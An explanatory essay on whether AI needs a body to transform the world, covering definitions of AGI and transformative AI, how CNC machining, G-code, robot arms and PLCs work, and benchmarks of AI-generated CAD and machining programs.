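# Computer-driven manufacturing, and whether AI needs a body to transform the world

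## Three questions about AI and bodies

Computer-driven manufacturing is the making of goods by machines that computers control. It is decades old, and anyone with a design can use it. Protolabs Network, which sells made-to-order parts online, describes the steps on its website. A customer picks a process, such as CNC machining (in which a computer moves the cutting tool), and uploads a CAD file, the digital design of the part. The site quotes a price within seconds, including shipping, quality control and, in some regions, customs, and updates it when the customer changes the material or quantity. Partner workshops do the machining, so the customer can get a solid metal part using only a keyboard and mouse. According to a 2024 version of the site, these workshops had more than 1,600 milling and turning machines. The company advertised lead times from five business days.

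An AI system that can operate a website could, in principle, place the same order. It would then have affected a piece of metal without being able to touch it. Cases like this make it unclear what people mean when they ask whether AI has, or needs, a body. They may be asking whether the AI has a body of its own, whether it can command machines that belong to somebody else, or whether it can rely on people to act on its instructions, as the workshop's staff do when they load the metal and pack the finished part. If the answer to one of these questions is no, the answer to the others could still be yes.

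"Does AI need a body?" also combines several questions that call for different evidence. One is whether a system could become intelligent without ever having had a body. The 2025 survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* describes the hypothesis that general intelligence can arise only in a system that acts physically on the world and learns from the results. The relevant evidence comes from biology, psychology and what AI systems have learned without bodies, and hardly at all from factories.

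Does a capable AI system, however it became capable, need a body of its own to have large effects? Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks it may not. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a "powerful AI" that has no physical embodiment but has every interface available to a person working from a computer. It can order materials, direct experiments, give instructions to people, and control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment. Amodei points out that plenty of people already act on behalf of someone they have never met. He also allows that the physical world's response time may limit such a system, and a good part of the disagreement is about how tight that limit is.

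The remaining question is whether AI could do without human labour. This is a much more demanding condition, because an AI could change the world through hired workers and still depend on them completely for its electricity, chips and metal parts. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers an economy in which machines do all physical production, including making more machines. Whether any particular AI has its own body would hardly matter in such an economy, which would depend on having enough working machines and no necessary job that only people can do.

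An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Someone might think that a system has to learn in a body but that, once trained, it could achieve most of its goals through a web browser. Someone else might think bodies are irrelevant to intelligence but still expect human labour to remain necessary for a very long time, because robots are hard to build and harder to maintain.

### Bodies and actuators

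Embodiment means having a physical body with sensors and moving parts through which a system perceives and acts. A fixed security camera is not embodied because it senses but moves nothing. An actuator is any device that turns a signal into physical movement or force, such as a motor, valve or gripper. Every body in this sense has actuators, but most actuators, such as those in washing machines, pumps and lifts, are not part of an AI's body. The computers that run a language model have motorized cooling fans, but these do not give the model a body because it does not perceive or act through them.

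The line between having a body and commanding a machine is sometimes blurry. One could fairly say that an AI has borrowed a body if it steers a distant robot arm for an afternoon, watching through a camera and correcting the arm as it goes, but not if it uploads a file to a workshop and waits a week. Amodei's description counts both as disembodied, which is reasonable if the question is what the AI owns. For most practical purposes, it matters more who controls the machine and whether the AI can rely on continued access to it.

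### AGI, with and without hands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, and people disagree about whether it requires a body. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wrote of systems that could serve in "essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001. Gubrud's wording leaves unclear whether the operations include physical work. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but it is also unclear whether AGI must do physical jobs such as roofing and nursing, which are economically valuable too.

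*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) sorts definitions of AGI by the choices behind them, including whether AGI needs a body. At one end is the coffee test of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which requires a machine to go into an average American home and make coffee. At the other is *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind framework that leaves out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find the omission mysterious, since physical tasks look no harder to test than mental ones, and they argue that ranking the mental above the physical is a value judgement. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives a milder account of the framework, in which physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for generality.

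*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, memory and visual processing. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors", so a system could score 100% and be unable to lift a cup. Perhaps the closest task to manual work is moving a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, quickly and accurately. They also warn that the score does not directly predict automation.

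Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, include control of a body. One of their ten faculties is generation, the ability to produce outputs, which covers control of "a body or robotic actuators" as well as control of a computer. They leave touch out of their detailed list, though they remark that it could prove highly useful for cooking or manufacturing. Three of them, Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe, had also worked on *Levels of AGI*, so the place of the body is unsettled even among people who have defined AGI together.

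Other writers use specific terms for AGI with a body. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) defines "embodied AGI" as AI that interacts as people do and performs varied, open-ended tasks in the real world at a human level. It also sets out a five-level scale and places the field, as of May 2025, between the lowest two levels. In *Physical AI* (2026), "physical AGI" must act effectively across different tasks, surroundings and bodies, and learn new skills without being redesigned for each task.

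These choices affect forecasts. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), a question on the prediction site Metaculus, includes a robotic criterion. The system has to assemble a model car, given suitable actuators and written instructions. In October 2025, forecasters' estimate was October 2033 for this question and August 2027 for a companion question about a "weakly general" system. The criteria differ in other ways too, so the six-year gap does not measure what the robotics alone adds, and both estimates are now more than a year old. A reader who saw only one of the dates could easily take it for the forecast of "AGI".

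From here on, AGI means AI that can do essentially all remote work at a competitive cost, where remote work is work that a person can do entirely through a computer and an internet connection. This is close to what Binder calls the core of the concept, an AI that can do people's work at a price that competes with their wages, but it covers only remote work. The definition is limited in this way so that it doesn't decide in advance, by including or ruling out robots, whether an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Binder argues that it could, which may well be right, but that is an empirical claim. In a related dispute over whether AGI has to think the way humans do, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a similar consideration, that an open empirical question should not be settled by definition.

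### Transformative AI

The other widely used term, transformative AI, is defined by its effects. It means, roughly, AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to guide the grant-making of Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving.

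In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that most people confuse transformative AI with talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far more modest change. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the original industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war. Much useful technology does not meet that standard. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) considers the surveillance that AI had already made possible, along with AI's effects on businesses, and finds that they fall far short of Karnofsky's standard. It then distinguishes several levels of transformation.

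Because the rough version leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which an AI can satisfy in any of three ways. The first is to be able to do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition. The second is to be able to do, at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up either most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. The third is to be part of a technology built on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition directly. Since either jobs or wages is enough for the second, an AI confined to a computer could meet the wage threshold well before it reached half of all jobs, if office work pays better than manual work.

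The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) have since defined transformative AI by its effect on total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. Their definition, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, requires AI to raise the growth of this productivity at least three- to fivefold, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports it. When the same three economists convened a conference on the subject in 2025, they asked participants to imagine Amodei's "country of geniuses" in a data centre and to work out what would follow, as they recall in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. This second description concerns what the AI can do, and AI could have these abilities without raising productivity growth that much. Agrawal and colleagues cite work by Ben Jones, who finds that physical experiments,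 regulatory approval and human adoption would hold back innovation even if AI intelligence were unlimited.

Consider an AI that does nothing but research. It reads the literature on batteries, proposes new materials and designs experiments, which human technicians carry out. It fails the coffee test. It also fails OpenAI's definition, since research is a small part of all valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues would object to its narrowness but not to its lack of hands. It could meet Karnofsky's rough definition if the batteries changed the world enough, and one of his own examples is an AI that analyses papers, generates hypotheses and designs experiments. Whether it meets his detailed definition is less clear. That version refers to AI fulfilling all the necessary functions of scientists, "unaided by humans", and mixing the chemicals is arguably one of those functions. The productivity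 test couldn't be applied until growth figures were available, and growth might stay low for years after a major discovery while companies built plants to make the new battery. So two people can agree on every fact about this system and still disagree over whether it is "transformative AI" and whether it needed a body to become so.

### Computer-driven and AI-driven machines

A computer-driven machine carries out a program. The mill that cuts a customer's bracket, for example, reads a list of positions and speeds and moves its tool accordingly. It repeats the same motions for every bracket and doesn't learn from them. If someone clamps the metal a few millimetres out of place and the mill has no probe to detect the error, it cuts in the wrong place. Most factory machines work this way. Binder notes that industrial robot arms have been more precise and more forceful than any human arm for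 over half a century, but they "could neither see nor think", so engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great cost.

In an AI-driven machine, a trained model determines the movements from what the sensors detect at that moment. Binder's examples are systems that learned from recordings of people operating machines remotely and can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

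An AI can also write the program that an ordinary mill follows. The mill is still only computer-driven, because the AI does all its work before the cutting starts. This arrangement is the easiest one for an AI without a body to use, because it needs no new kind of machine on the factory floor.

A machine that accepts a file will accept it from a person or an AI, so decades of putting computers into factories have, as a side effect, given AI systems a way to issue orders. But this digital interface covers only the part of the job that somebody has already turned into code. People still have to judge whether the workshop can make the design, decide how to hold the metal, load it, notice that a cutter has worn down, lift the part out, file off the sharp edges and measure the result. Protolabs Network's customers pay for some of this work without seeing it, since the price on the screen includes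 quality control. If a workshop doubled its number of computer-driven mills, an AI could order twice as much from it, but somebody would still have to do all these things for every new part.

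## How a design file becomes a machined part

Suppose the part is a flat aluminium bracket, 100 mm long, 60 mm wide and 10 mm thick, with a few holes through it. An engineer draws it in CAD software, which stores the shape as exact surfaces joined along their edges. Each hole is stored as a true cylinder, so other programs can read its diameter from the file. Notes on the drawing add details the shape doesn't include, such as which holes need threads, how smooth the faces should be, and the tolerance, meaning how far a dimension may differ from the drawing. If the width has a tolerance of 0.1 mm either way, a bracket 60.08 mm wide is acceptable, but one 60.12 mm wide needs another cut.

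CAM software turns the shape into tool movements, but a person makes many of the decisions. *MillBill* (2026), a paper on an AI agent that writes machining programs, describes how a CAM programmer chooses the operations for each feature and their order, the cutters, the speeds, and the sides from which to approach the metal. Workshops usually machine the reference faces first, then cut everything roughly to shape, finish the surfaces, make the holes, and remove the sharp edges last. The software calculates the tool's path for each operation and simulates the result. Engineers have tried for decades to automate this planning, but in practice it still depends on experts.

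Choosing which sides to cut from is hard because a cutter has a limited length and sits in a holder much wider than itself. A deep, narrow pocket can be visible from above but out of reach. If the cutter can't get to everything from one side, somebody has to unclamp the part, turn it and clamp it again. Machinists call each clamped position a setup.

### A few lines of G-code

The CAM software's output is a text file in G-code, the most common language for CNC machines. X runs from left to right, Y from front to back and Z upwards, all in millimetres from the top front left corner of the finished bracket. These lines trim the back edge, with explanations in brackets:

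```
G21 G90 G17      (use millimetres and absolute positions)
G54              (measure from the corner of the bracket)
T1 M6            (fetch tool 1, a 10 mm cutter with three teeth)
S6366 M3         (turn it clockwise at 6,366 rpm)
G0 X-10 Y65      (move quickly to a point beside the metal)
G0 G43 H1 Z5     (allow for the tool's length, stop 5 mm above the top)
G1 Z-10 F300     (go down at 300 mm per minute)
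G1 X110 F955     (cut along the edge at 955 mm per minute)
G0 Z50           (lift clear)
M5               (stop the spindle)
M30              (end the program)
```

The finished edge is at Y = 60, but the program sends the cutter to Y = 65 because the position refers to the cutter's centre, and the cutter has a radius of 5 mm. The bracket is 100 mm long, but the pass is 120 mm long so that the cutter starts and finishes clear of the metal.

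The spindle speed depends on the cutting speed, which is how fast the teeth should move through the metal. For a cutting speed of v metres per minute and a cutter D millimetres in diameter, the spindle must turn at n = 1000v/(πD) revolutions per minute. Here πD is the distance a tooth travels in one turn, and 1000 converts metres to millimetres. For a 10 mm cutter at 200 m/min, n is about 6,370 rpm. A 5 mm cutter would need about 12,700 rpm for the same cutting speed. The machine simulated in *MillBill* is limited to 12,000 rpm, so a programmer would have to accept a lower cutting speed.

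The feed, the speed of the whole cutter along the edge, depends on how much metal each tooth should take. With three teeth and 0.05 mm per tooth, the cutter advances 0.15 mm per turn, or about 955 mm per minute. The 120 mm pass therefore takes about 7.5 seconds, and clamping the metal can easily take longer.

### How the machine keeps to the path

The line of code for cutting the edge gives only an end point and a speed. The machine's built-in computer, called the controller, calculates the positions in between, typically a thousand or more every second. At 955 mm per minute, the cutter moves about 0.016 mm in a thousandth of a second.

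A servo motor drives each axis, usually by turning a long screw that pushes the table or the spindle along. A sensor measures how far the axis has moved. The controller subtracts the measured position from the commanded one, adjusts the motor to shrink the difference, and repeats. If the command is X = 50.000 and the sensor reads 49.990, the axis is 0.010 mm behind and the motor has to speed up.

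In the simplest version of this loop, the controller commands a speed proportional to the error, v = Ke, where e is the error and K is a constant that the machine's builder sets. The axis therefore has to lag slightly to keep moving. With K at 100 per second, it lags by about 0.16 mm at 955 mm per minute. On a straight cut the lag only delays the cutter, but it rounds off corners because one axis starts moving before the other has reached its position. Most controllers therefore add the expected speed to the command in advance and use feedback to correct the remaining error.

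A machine's accuracy depends heavily on its sensor. Some machines measure the motor's rotation and infer the table's position, which misses any stretching of the screw as it warms up. Others read a finely marked scale alongside the table. Such parts are hard to make. *我国高档数控机床与机器人产业十年发展回顾及展望* (陈, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a review of China's machine tool industry, reports that the country still imports high-precision scales, position sensors and bearings for its advanced machines.

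Even a perfect scale measures only the position of the machine's axis, so somebody has to measure the bracket itself. If the cutter bends or the metal slips in its clamp, the cut can be wrong even though the axis goes exactly where the program sends it and the controller registers no error.

### From punched tape to most new machines

Automatic machine tools are older than computers. Some nineteenth-century lathes used cams, which were shaped pieces of metal that pushed the tool in and out as they turned. To make a different part, a workshop had to make new cams. Numerical control replaced the cams with a list of numbers.

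In the 1940s John Parsons and his chief engineer, Frank Stulen, used punched-card calculating machines to find points along the curve of a helicopter rotor blade. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the idea into a milling machine whose motors followed positions on punched tape, and demonstrated it in 1952. Writing the numbers by hand was tedious, so from 1956 Douglas Ross led work at MIT on APT, a language in which a programmer described the geometry and a computer calculated the tool's path. The first G-code standard dates from 1963. Japanese companies took up the technology early, and in 1982 Japan overtook the United States as the largest producer of numerically controlled machines, according to the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *Progress of Japan's Machine Tool Industry* (2025).

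Most new machine tools made in Japan are now numerically controlled. In 2024 they made up 93.5% of the value of Japan's output, according to JMTBA's *Machine Tool Production* (2025), and about 83% of the machines (41,965 of 50,449). The share by value is higher because a numerically controlled machine cost about 20 million yen on average and the others about 7 million. These government figures cover new machines from plants with at least 50 employees, so they don't show how many older, hand-operated machines are still in use. In 2025 the share by value was again about 93%, based on figures in Seisanzai Japan's *Japan machine tool market 2025* (2026). The share of orders was higher, at 98.4% by value, according to JMTBA's annual survey of numerically controlled machines, *2025年数値制御（NC）工作機械生産実績等調査* (2026).

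The Japanese share can't be assumed to hold worldwide. China made 868,000 metal-cutting machine tools in 2025, by 陈 and colleagues' count, about seventeen times Japan's 2024 total, and its mix of cheap and expensive machines may be quite different.

### 3D printing

3D printing follows the same steps, but the printer adds material instead of cutting it away. The designer makes a CAD model, and a program called a slicer, which does the job of CAM, divides the model into thin horizontal layers and plans a path for each. Many printers then follow these paths as G-code. A common type melts plastic and lays it down through a moving nozzle, while some metal printers melt powder with a laser. Building in layers allows a part to have internal channels that no cutter could reach. But overhanging sections often need temporary supports, which somebody has to break or cut off. A printed metal part may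 also need CNC milling if its surfaces must fit closely against another part.

### Designs and programs written by AI

An AI can write the design, the machining program, or both. For a design, a language model usually writes a short program that builds the shape, often with the Python library CadQuery. This lets the model use what it has learned about code in general.

AI models now have little trouble generating simple shapes. *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (2026) tested seven models on 97 cases, including plates, L-shaped brackets and cylinders. Software identified faults in each attempt so that the model could try again. Four of the models produced a valid shape in all but one case. The weaker models left out features or produced broken geometry. Cylinders were the hardest category, which is slightly surprising because they are easy to describe.

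Complicated shapes have been much harder, at least for models several generations old. *Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 test cases. Even with up to three retries, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed to produce a valid shape for 11% of the simplest cases and 68% of those with features such as a profile swept along a curve. One specialized system, Text2CAD, produced valid shapes for all but 2% of the hardest cases, but those shapes had almost no overlap with the correct ones.

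Newer AI systems produce far fewer invalid CAD models. *CAD-WAM* (2026) compares ten systems, including a specialized one built for the paper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate of invalid models, below the specialized system's 0.67%, but the specialized system matched the intended shapes more closely. Wang and colleagues used different test cases, so the difference between the two papers' failure rates does not measure progress.

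Some failures may come from unclear requests. *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced invalid models in about 54.5% of cases on an older set of descriptions and about 13% on a new, more carefully specified set. This difference probably overstates the benefit of clear wording, because the new set contains only descriptions from which another AI model had already rebuilt the shape. AI can also check its own work. *CADSmith* (2026) describes a group of agents that run the code, measure the resulting shape and repair it, with up to three retries when the code crashes and five when the geometry is wrong.

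Products with several parts are harder still, since the parts have to fit each other. *MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 106 such designs, many of them for CNC milling. GPT-6 Astra wrote code that ran in 99% of cases, but its designs passed every check in only 58%, compared with 35% for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. The checks covered the geometry, the joints between parts and whether the design would do its job, with another AI model judging the last of these. Where GPT-6 Astra's joints could be compared with the reference, the gap between the parts was off by a third of a millimetre on average, enough to make a snug joint loose or impossible to assemble.

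Language models have also become better at writing machining programs. A review in *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) found that early ChatGPT models could write G-code for little beyond simple operations such as drilling. *GLLM* (2025) tested small models on six tasks. The best model succeeded about 80% of the time with loosely worded requests and every time with structured ones.

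*MillBill* sets a much harder test, using 100 parts from a public library of CAD models. Each part comes with a block or bar of raw material, a specified metal or plastic, and a library of 75 cutters. GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, each had to read the files and write its own software to produce the G-code. The MillBill agent uses the same Qwen model, but only to choose operations, tools and cutting speeds, while ordinary geometric software calculates the paths. A simulator then cut each part virtually and measured how much of its surface lay within 0.1 mm of the design.

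| System | Parts scored | Surface within 0.1 mm | Surface cut too deep | Surface with metal left on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MillBill | 100 | 97.4% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| MillBill with no language model | 100 | 97.0% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99 | 94.3% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 83.0% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B alone | 82 | 7.9% | 39.0% | 53.5% |

Qwen alone did worse than leaving the raw material uncut, which would have scored 10.6%. The larger models mostly made mistakes in converting coordinates for parts lying on their sides and in allowing for the size of the tool. Some also added passes to remove sharp edges, and these passes cut into the part. A program with errors like these still runs, but it machines the wrong shape.

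The percentages measure correct surface area, not finished parts. A bracket with 97% of its surface correct is still scrap if the tool gouges one of its holes, whereas leftover metal can be removed in another pass. The percentages are also averages, and results varied widely between parts. GPT-6 Astra got 100% of the surface right on one part and 1.1% on another.

MillBill's lead over GPT-6 Astra is partly due to the rules. MillBill could simulate a program and revise it up to twice for each setup, while GPT-6 Astra got no feedback and had a budget of two dollars per part. MillBill's first attempts scored 95.6%, so more than half of its lead came from the revisions. At a stricter tolerance of 0.05 mm, GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead. The first two rows of the table may be a more informative comparison. Removing the language model from MillBill lowered its score by less than half a percentage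 point, which suggests that an AI without unusual spatial ability could produce good programs for parts like these if it had the right software to use.

The parts were fairly favourable, because the selection excluded almost anything that a three-axis machine could not reach. MillBill does not handle parts that need the cutter to tilt as it moves. About 16% of the numerically controlled machines that JMTBA's members shipped in 2025 had five or more controlled axes.

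### What people do at the machine

*MillBill* used a simulation and cut no metal. The simulation leaves out clamps, cutter bending, vibration and wear, which take up much of a machinist's time. *MillBill* acknowledges that a program that passes in simulation may fail on a machine.

The 100 test parts needed 430 setups in total. For each setup on a basic three-axis machine, somebody positions the part, clamps it and tells the controller where its corner is. The clamp has to resist the force of the cutter without squeezing the part out of shape, and stay out of the cutter's path. The G-code above cuts the full depth of the bracket's back edge, so if a machinist gripped the metal in a vice by its front and back edges, the cutter would hit the jaw, and nothing in the program would prevent it. A robot can load identical pieces all night, but usually only after a person has worked out how to hold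 them.

Choosing tools is partly a software problem, and MillBill handles it by picking the largest cutter in its library that fits. A workshop may not have that cutter, or may have only a worn one. Somebody also has to load the tools into the machine and make sure the controller has their correct lengths and diameters.

Cutter wear changes the size of the part. If the cutter's radius has shrunk from 5 mm to 4.97 mm, the program above leaves the bracket 0.03 mm too wide, even though every axis moved correctly. The operator usually enters a small correction at the controller and replaces the cutter before it wears much further.

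Chatter is a self-reinforcing vibration. Each tooth cuts a surface that the previous tooth left slightly wavy, so the thickness of the chip varies. This changes the force on the cutter, which shakes and leaves new waves. In the example, a tooth strikes the metal about 318 times a second. Depending on how that rate relates to the natural frequency of the tool or the part, the vibration can grow, causing a loud noise and a ridged surface. A machinist who hears it may change the spindle speed, take a shallower cut or fit a shorter tool. Sensors can detect chatter too, but the best response depends on the machine, tool and clamp.

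Checking the bracket also takes some judgement. A machinist might measure the width with a micrometer and send a more demanding part to a coordinate measuring machine, which touches the surface at many points and compares them with the CAD model. Temperature matters, since an aluminium bracket that is 20°C too warm measures nearly 0.03 mm too wide. Some CNC machines carry a probe that measures the part while it is still clamped, and a workshop making thousands of brackets can program the machine to correct itself from the readings. For a single bracket, it is often quicker for the machinist to measure it, adjust the correction and rerun the last pass.

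## Robot arms, line controllers and factories with few workers

A workshop that makes thousands of identical brackets can put a robot arm next to the mill to load the raw pieces and take out the finished ones. Like the mill, the arm follows a list of positions, but its controller does more arithmetic. Each of the mill's motors moves the cutter along one straight axis, so a change in X involves only the X motor. The arm's motors turn joints, and the controller usually has to turn several joints by different amounts to move the gripper 10 mm to the right.

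### How an arm reaches a point

Suppose an arm with two links moves in a horizontal plane above a table. The upper arm is 0.5 m long from shoulder to elbow, and the forearm is 0.4 m long from elbow to gripper. The shoulder is at (0, 0), and the gripper has to reach a part at (0.6, 0.3), in metres. The controller needs the shoulder angle, measured anticlockwise from the X axis, and the elbow angle, which is zero when the arm is straight.

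The square of the distance from the shoulder to the part is 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45, so the part is about 0.67 m away. The shoulder, elbow and part form a triangle with three known sides, and the law of cosines gives the elbow angle:

```
cos(elbow) = (0.45 - 0.5² - 0.4²) / (2 × 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.1
elbow      = 84.3°

direction of the part from the shoulder = atan(0.3 / 0.6) = 26.6°
offset caused by the bent elbow
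   = atan(0.4 sin(elbow) / (0.5 + 0.4 cos(elbow)))        = 36.4°
shoulder   = 26.6° - 36.4°                                = -9.8°
```

The offset arises because the gripper is not in line with the upper arm once the elbow bends. The upper arm must therefore point about 10° below the X axis to put the gripper 27° above it.

A second solution works equally well, with the shoulder at 63° and the elbow bent 84.3° the other way. Controllers generally keep the elbow bent the way it already is, since switching means swinging it across the workspace. If the part were more than 0.9 m away, the formula would require an angle whose cosine is greater than 1, which is impossible, so the controller would report that the point is out of reach.

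The gripper's route also matters. Suppose the gripper must next go to (0.3, 0.6). That point is the same distance from the shoulder as the current one, so the elbow angle is the same at both and the arm could get there by turning only its shoulder, by about 37°. But the gripper would then swing along an arc that bulges 34 mm outside the straight line between the points, which is too far off for laying a bead of glue along a straight seam. To stay on the line, the elbow has to bend to about 91° halfway and then open again. The controller therefore divides the line into many small steps and solves the triangle again for each one.

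Many assembly lines use SCARA arms, which are much like this one but add a vertical axis and a wrist that turns. The more familiar six-axis arm can also tilt its gripper in any direction, and it may have up to eight ways to reach the same position. The servo loop at each joint works like the one on a mill's axis, but an arm magnifies errors. If the shoulder in the example is off by a hundredth of a degree, the gripper misses by more than a tenth of a millimetre.

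Traditionally, a technician programs an arm by driving it to each position with a handheld control, the teach pendant, and saving the joint angles. The technician then adds speeds and commands such as "close the gripper". This method tolerates some error in the controller's model of the arm. If the forearm is 401 mm long instead of 400, a calculated position will be 1 mm out, but a taught one will still be right, because the technician lined up the real gripper with the real part. Programmers can also write the program in a simulation while the factory keeps running, though somebody usually has to correct the points on the real arm afterwards.

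The robot's program contains little more than positions, so if a bracket arrives 20 mm too far to the left, the gripper misses it. Engineers prevent this by using trays that hold every bracket in the same place, or by adding a camera that measures where the bracket is and shifts the taught position to match. Much of the cost of using robots comes from making their surroundings predictable.

### The controller that runs the line

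The mill and the arm each have their own controller, and on most lines a programmable logic controller (PLC) stops the arm from reaching into the mill while the spindle is turning. General Motors asked for such a device in 1968 to replace cabinets full of relays, electrically operated switches that technicians had to rewire whenever the line changed.

A PLC repeats three steps. It reads all its inputs, such as door switches and light sensors, and stores their values. It runs its program from beginning to end using the stored values, and then it sets all its outputs, which drive motors, valves and warning lamps. A cycle often takes somewhere between one and a few tens of milliseconds. Here is one line from a program for a conveyor:

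```
Motor := (StartButton OR Motor) AND NOT StopButton AND GuardClosed;
```

When an operator presses the start button, the motor turns on. The word "Motor" on the right refers to its state in the previous cycle, so the motor keeps running after the operator lets go. If somebody presses stop or opens the guard, the expression becomes false and the motor turns off at the end of the cycle. Closing the guard again doesn't restart it. (Factories normally add separate safety circuits, because nobody wants an injury to depend on one line of ordinary code.)

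The cycle's length limits how fast the line can respond. Suppose a cycle takes 10 milliseconds and a box on the conveyor reaches a light sensor just after the PLC has read its inputs. The PLC registers the box 10 milliseconds later and operates the pusher 10 milliseconds after that. At half a metre per second, the box has moved 10 mm by then. An engineer can allow for 10 mm as long as the delay never gets longer. A large language model that takes several seconds to answer, and may answer differently the next time, is therefore a poor substitute for the PLC. It could write the PLC's program in advance, though, just as it can for a mill.

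The PLC's program for the mill and the arm is mostly a series of permissions. The PLC lets the arm enter only after the mill signals that its spindle has stopped and its door is open. Once the arm signals that it has left the bracket inside and withdrawn, the PLC commands the mill to close the door and start cutting.

### Deciding what to make next

In a larger plant, software called a manufacturing execution system sits above the PLCs. It decides which job goes to which machine, records where each batch is and sends out the right program. A scheduler, which may be a separate product, works out the order of the jobs.

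The order of jobs can matter a lot. Suppose a plant has one mill and one grinder. Job A needs four hours of milling and then one hour of grinding, and job B needs one hour of milling and then four of grinding. If A goes first, the grinder is idle for the first four hours, and both jobs are finished after nine hours. If B goes first, the grinder starts after one hour, and both are finished after six. A person can easily find the best order for two jobs, but ten jobs can go through a single machine in more than 3.6 million orders. Schedulers usually use rules of thumb or search for a good schedule without checking every possibility, and they search again when a machine breaks down.

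### AI that writes control programs

Language models can already write much of the code at this level. In *LLM4PLC*, Fakih and colleagues (2024) had models write PLC programs, ran each attempt through a compiler and a tool that checks whether the logic can ever violate a stated rule, and returned the errors to the model for another attempt. The share of successful programs rose from 47% to 72%, and experts' ratings of the code rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. Those models are several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current ones can do. The method should still be useful, because software can check a rule such as "the arm never enters while the spindle is turning".

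In *Spec2Control*, Koziolek and colleagues (2025) present software for the larger control systems that run refineries, power stations and steel mills. It turns an engineer's written description of how a process should behave into a control diagram. On 65 test cases it made 98.6% of the connections correctly, and they estimate that it saves 94–96% of the human labour of drawing up the control logic. ABB is building it into its engineering tools. Somebody still has to find the wrong connections, about one in seventy. Engineers also have to write the descriptions, and technicians have to wire the sensors and test the plant.

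### Five million robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association whose members include the main robot makers, publishes the standard count of industrial robots. The IFR (2026) uses an international definition of an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". The two-link arm above has only two axes, so it would not qualify. IFR's *Press conference on World Robotics 2025* (2025) also excludes software bots, self-driving cars and remote-controlled drones. CNC machine tools are not manipulators by this definition, so a workshop full of computer-driven mills could have no robots.

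About 5 million industrial robots were in use at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). This is an estimate based on past sales and an assumed working life. Factories installed a record 603,000 robots in 2025, Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*. The IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

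| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 193 |
| United States | about 38,500 | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 1,066 |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | 469 |

China installed more robots than the rest of the world combined, but it has so many factory workers that it ranks only nineteenth for robots per worker, according to Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania* (2026). South Korea ranks first, with roughly one robot for every nine workers, and Singapore second, with 873 per 10,000. The world average is 152 per 10,000, or one for every 66 workers, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026).

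That average cannot be compared with some figures still in circulation. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, gave a world average of 177 for 2024, but by June 2026 a presentation from the IFR (2026) put the average for the same year at 132. Asia's figure had dropped from 204 to 131, while those for Europe and the Americas had not changed. The drop is probably due to a larger count of Chinese factory workers, since Interempresas notes that China's figure now relies on the national economic census. Comparing the old 177 with the new 152 would wrongly suggest that factories were getting rid of robots.

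Electronics companies bought the most new robots in 2024, with 24% of the total, according to Müller's figures. Car makers bought 23%, the metal and machinery industry 16%, plastics and chemicals 5%, and food 4%. Suppliers did not report the industry for another 14%. The mix varies by country. In the United States, car makers bought about 13,500 of the 38,000 robots in the preliminary count for 2025, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). In China, the metal and machinery industry bought 78,700, up 44% in a year and almost level with car makers, as Popa reports.

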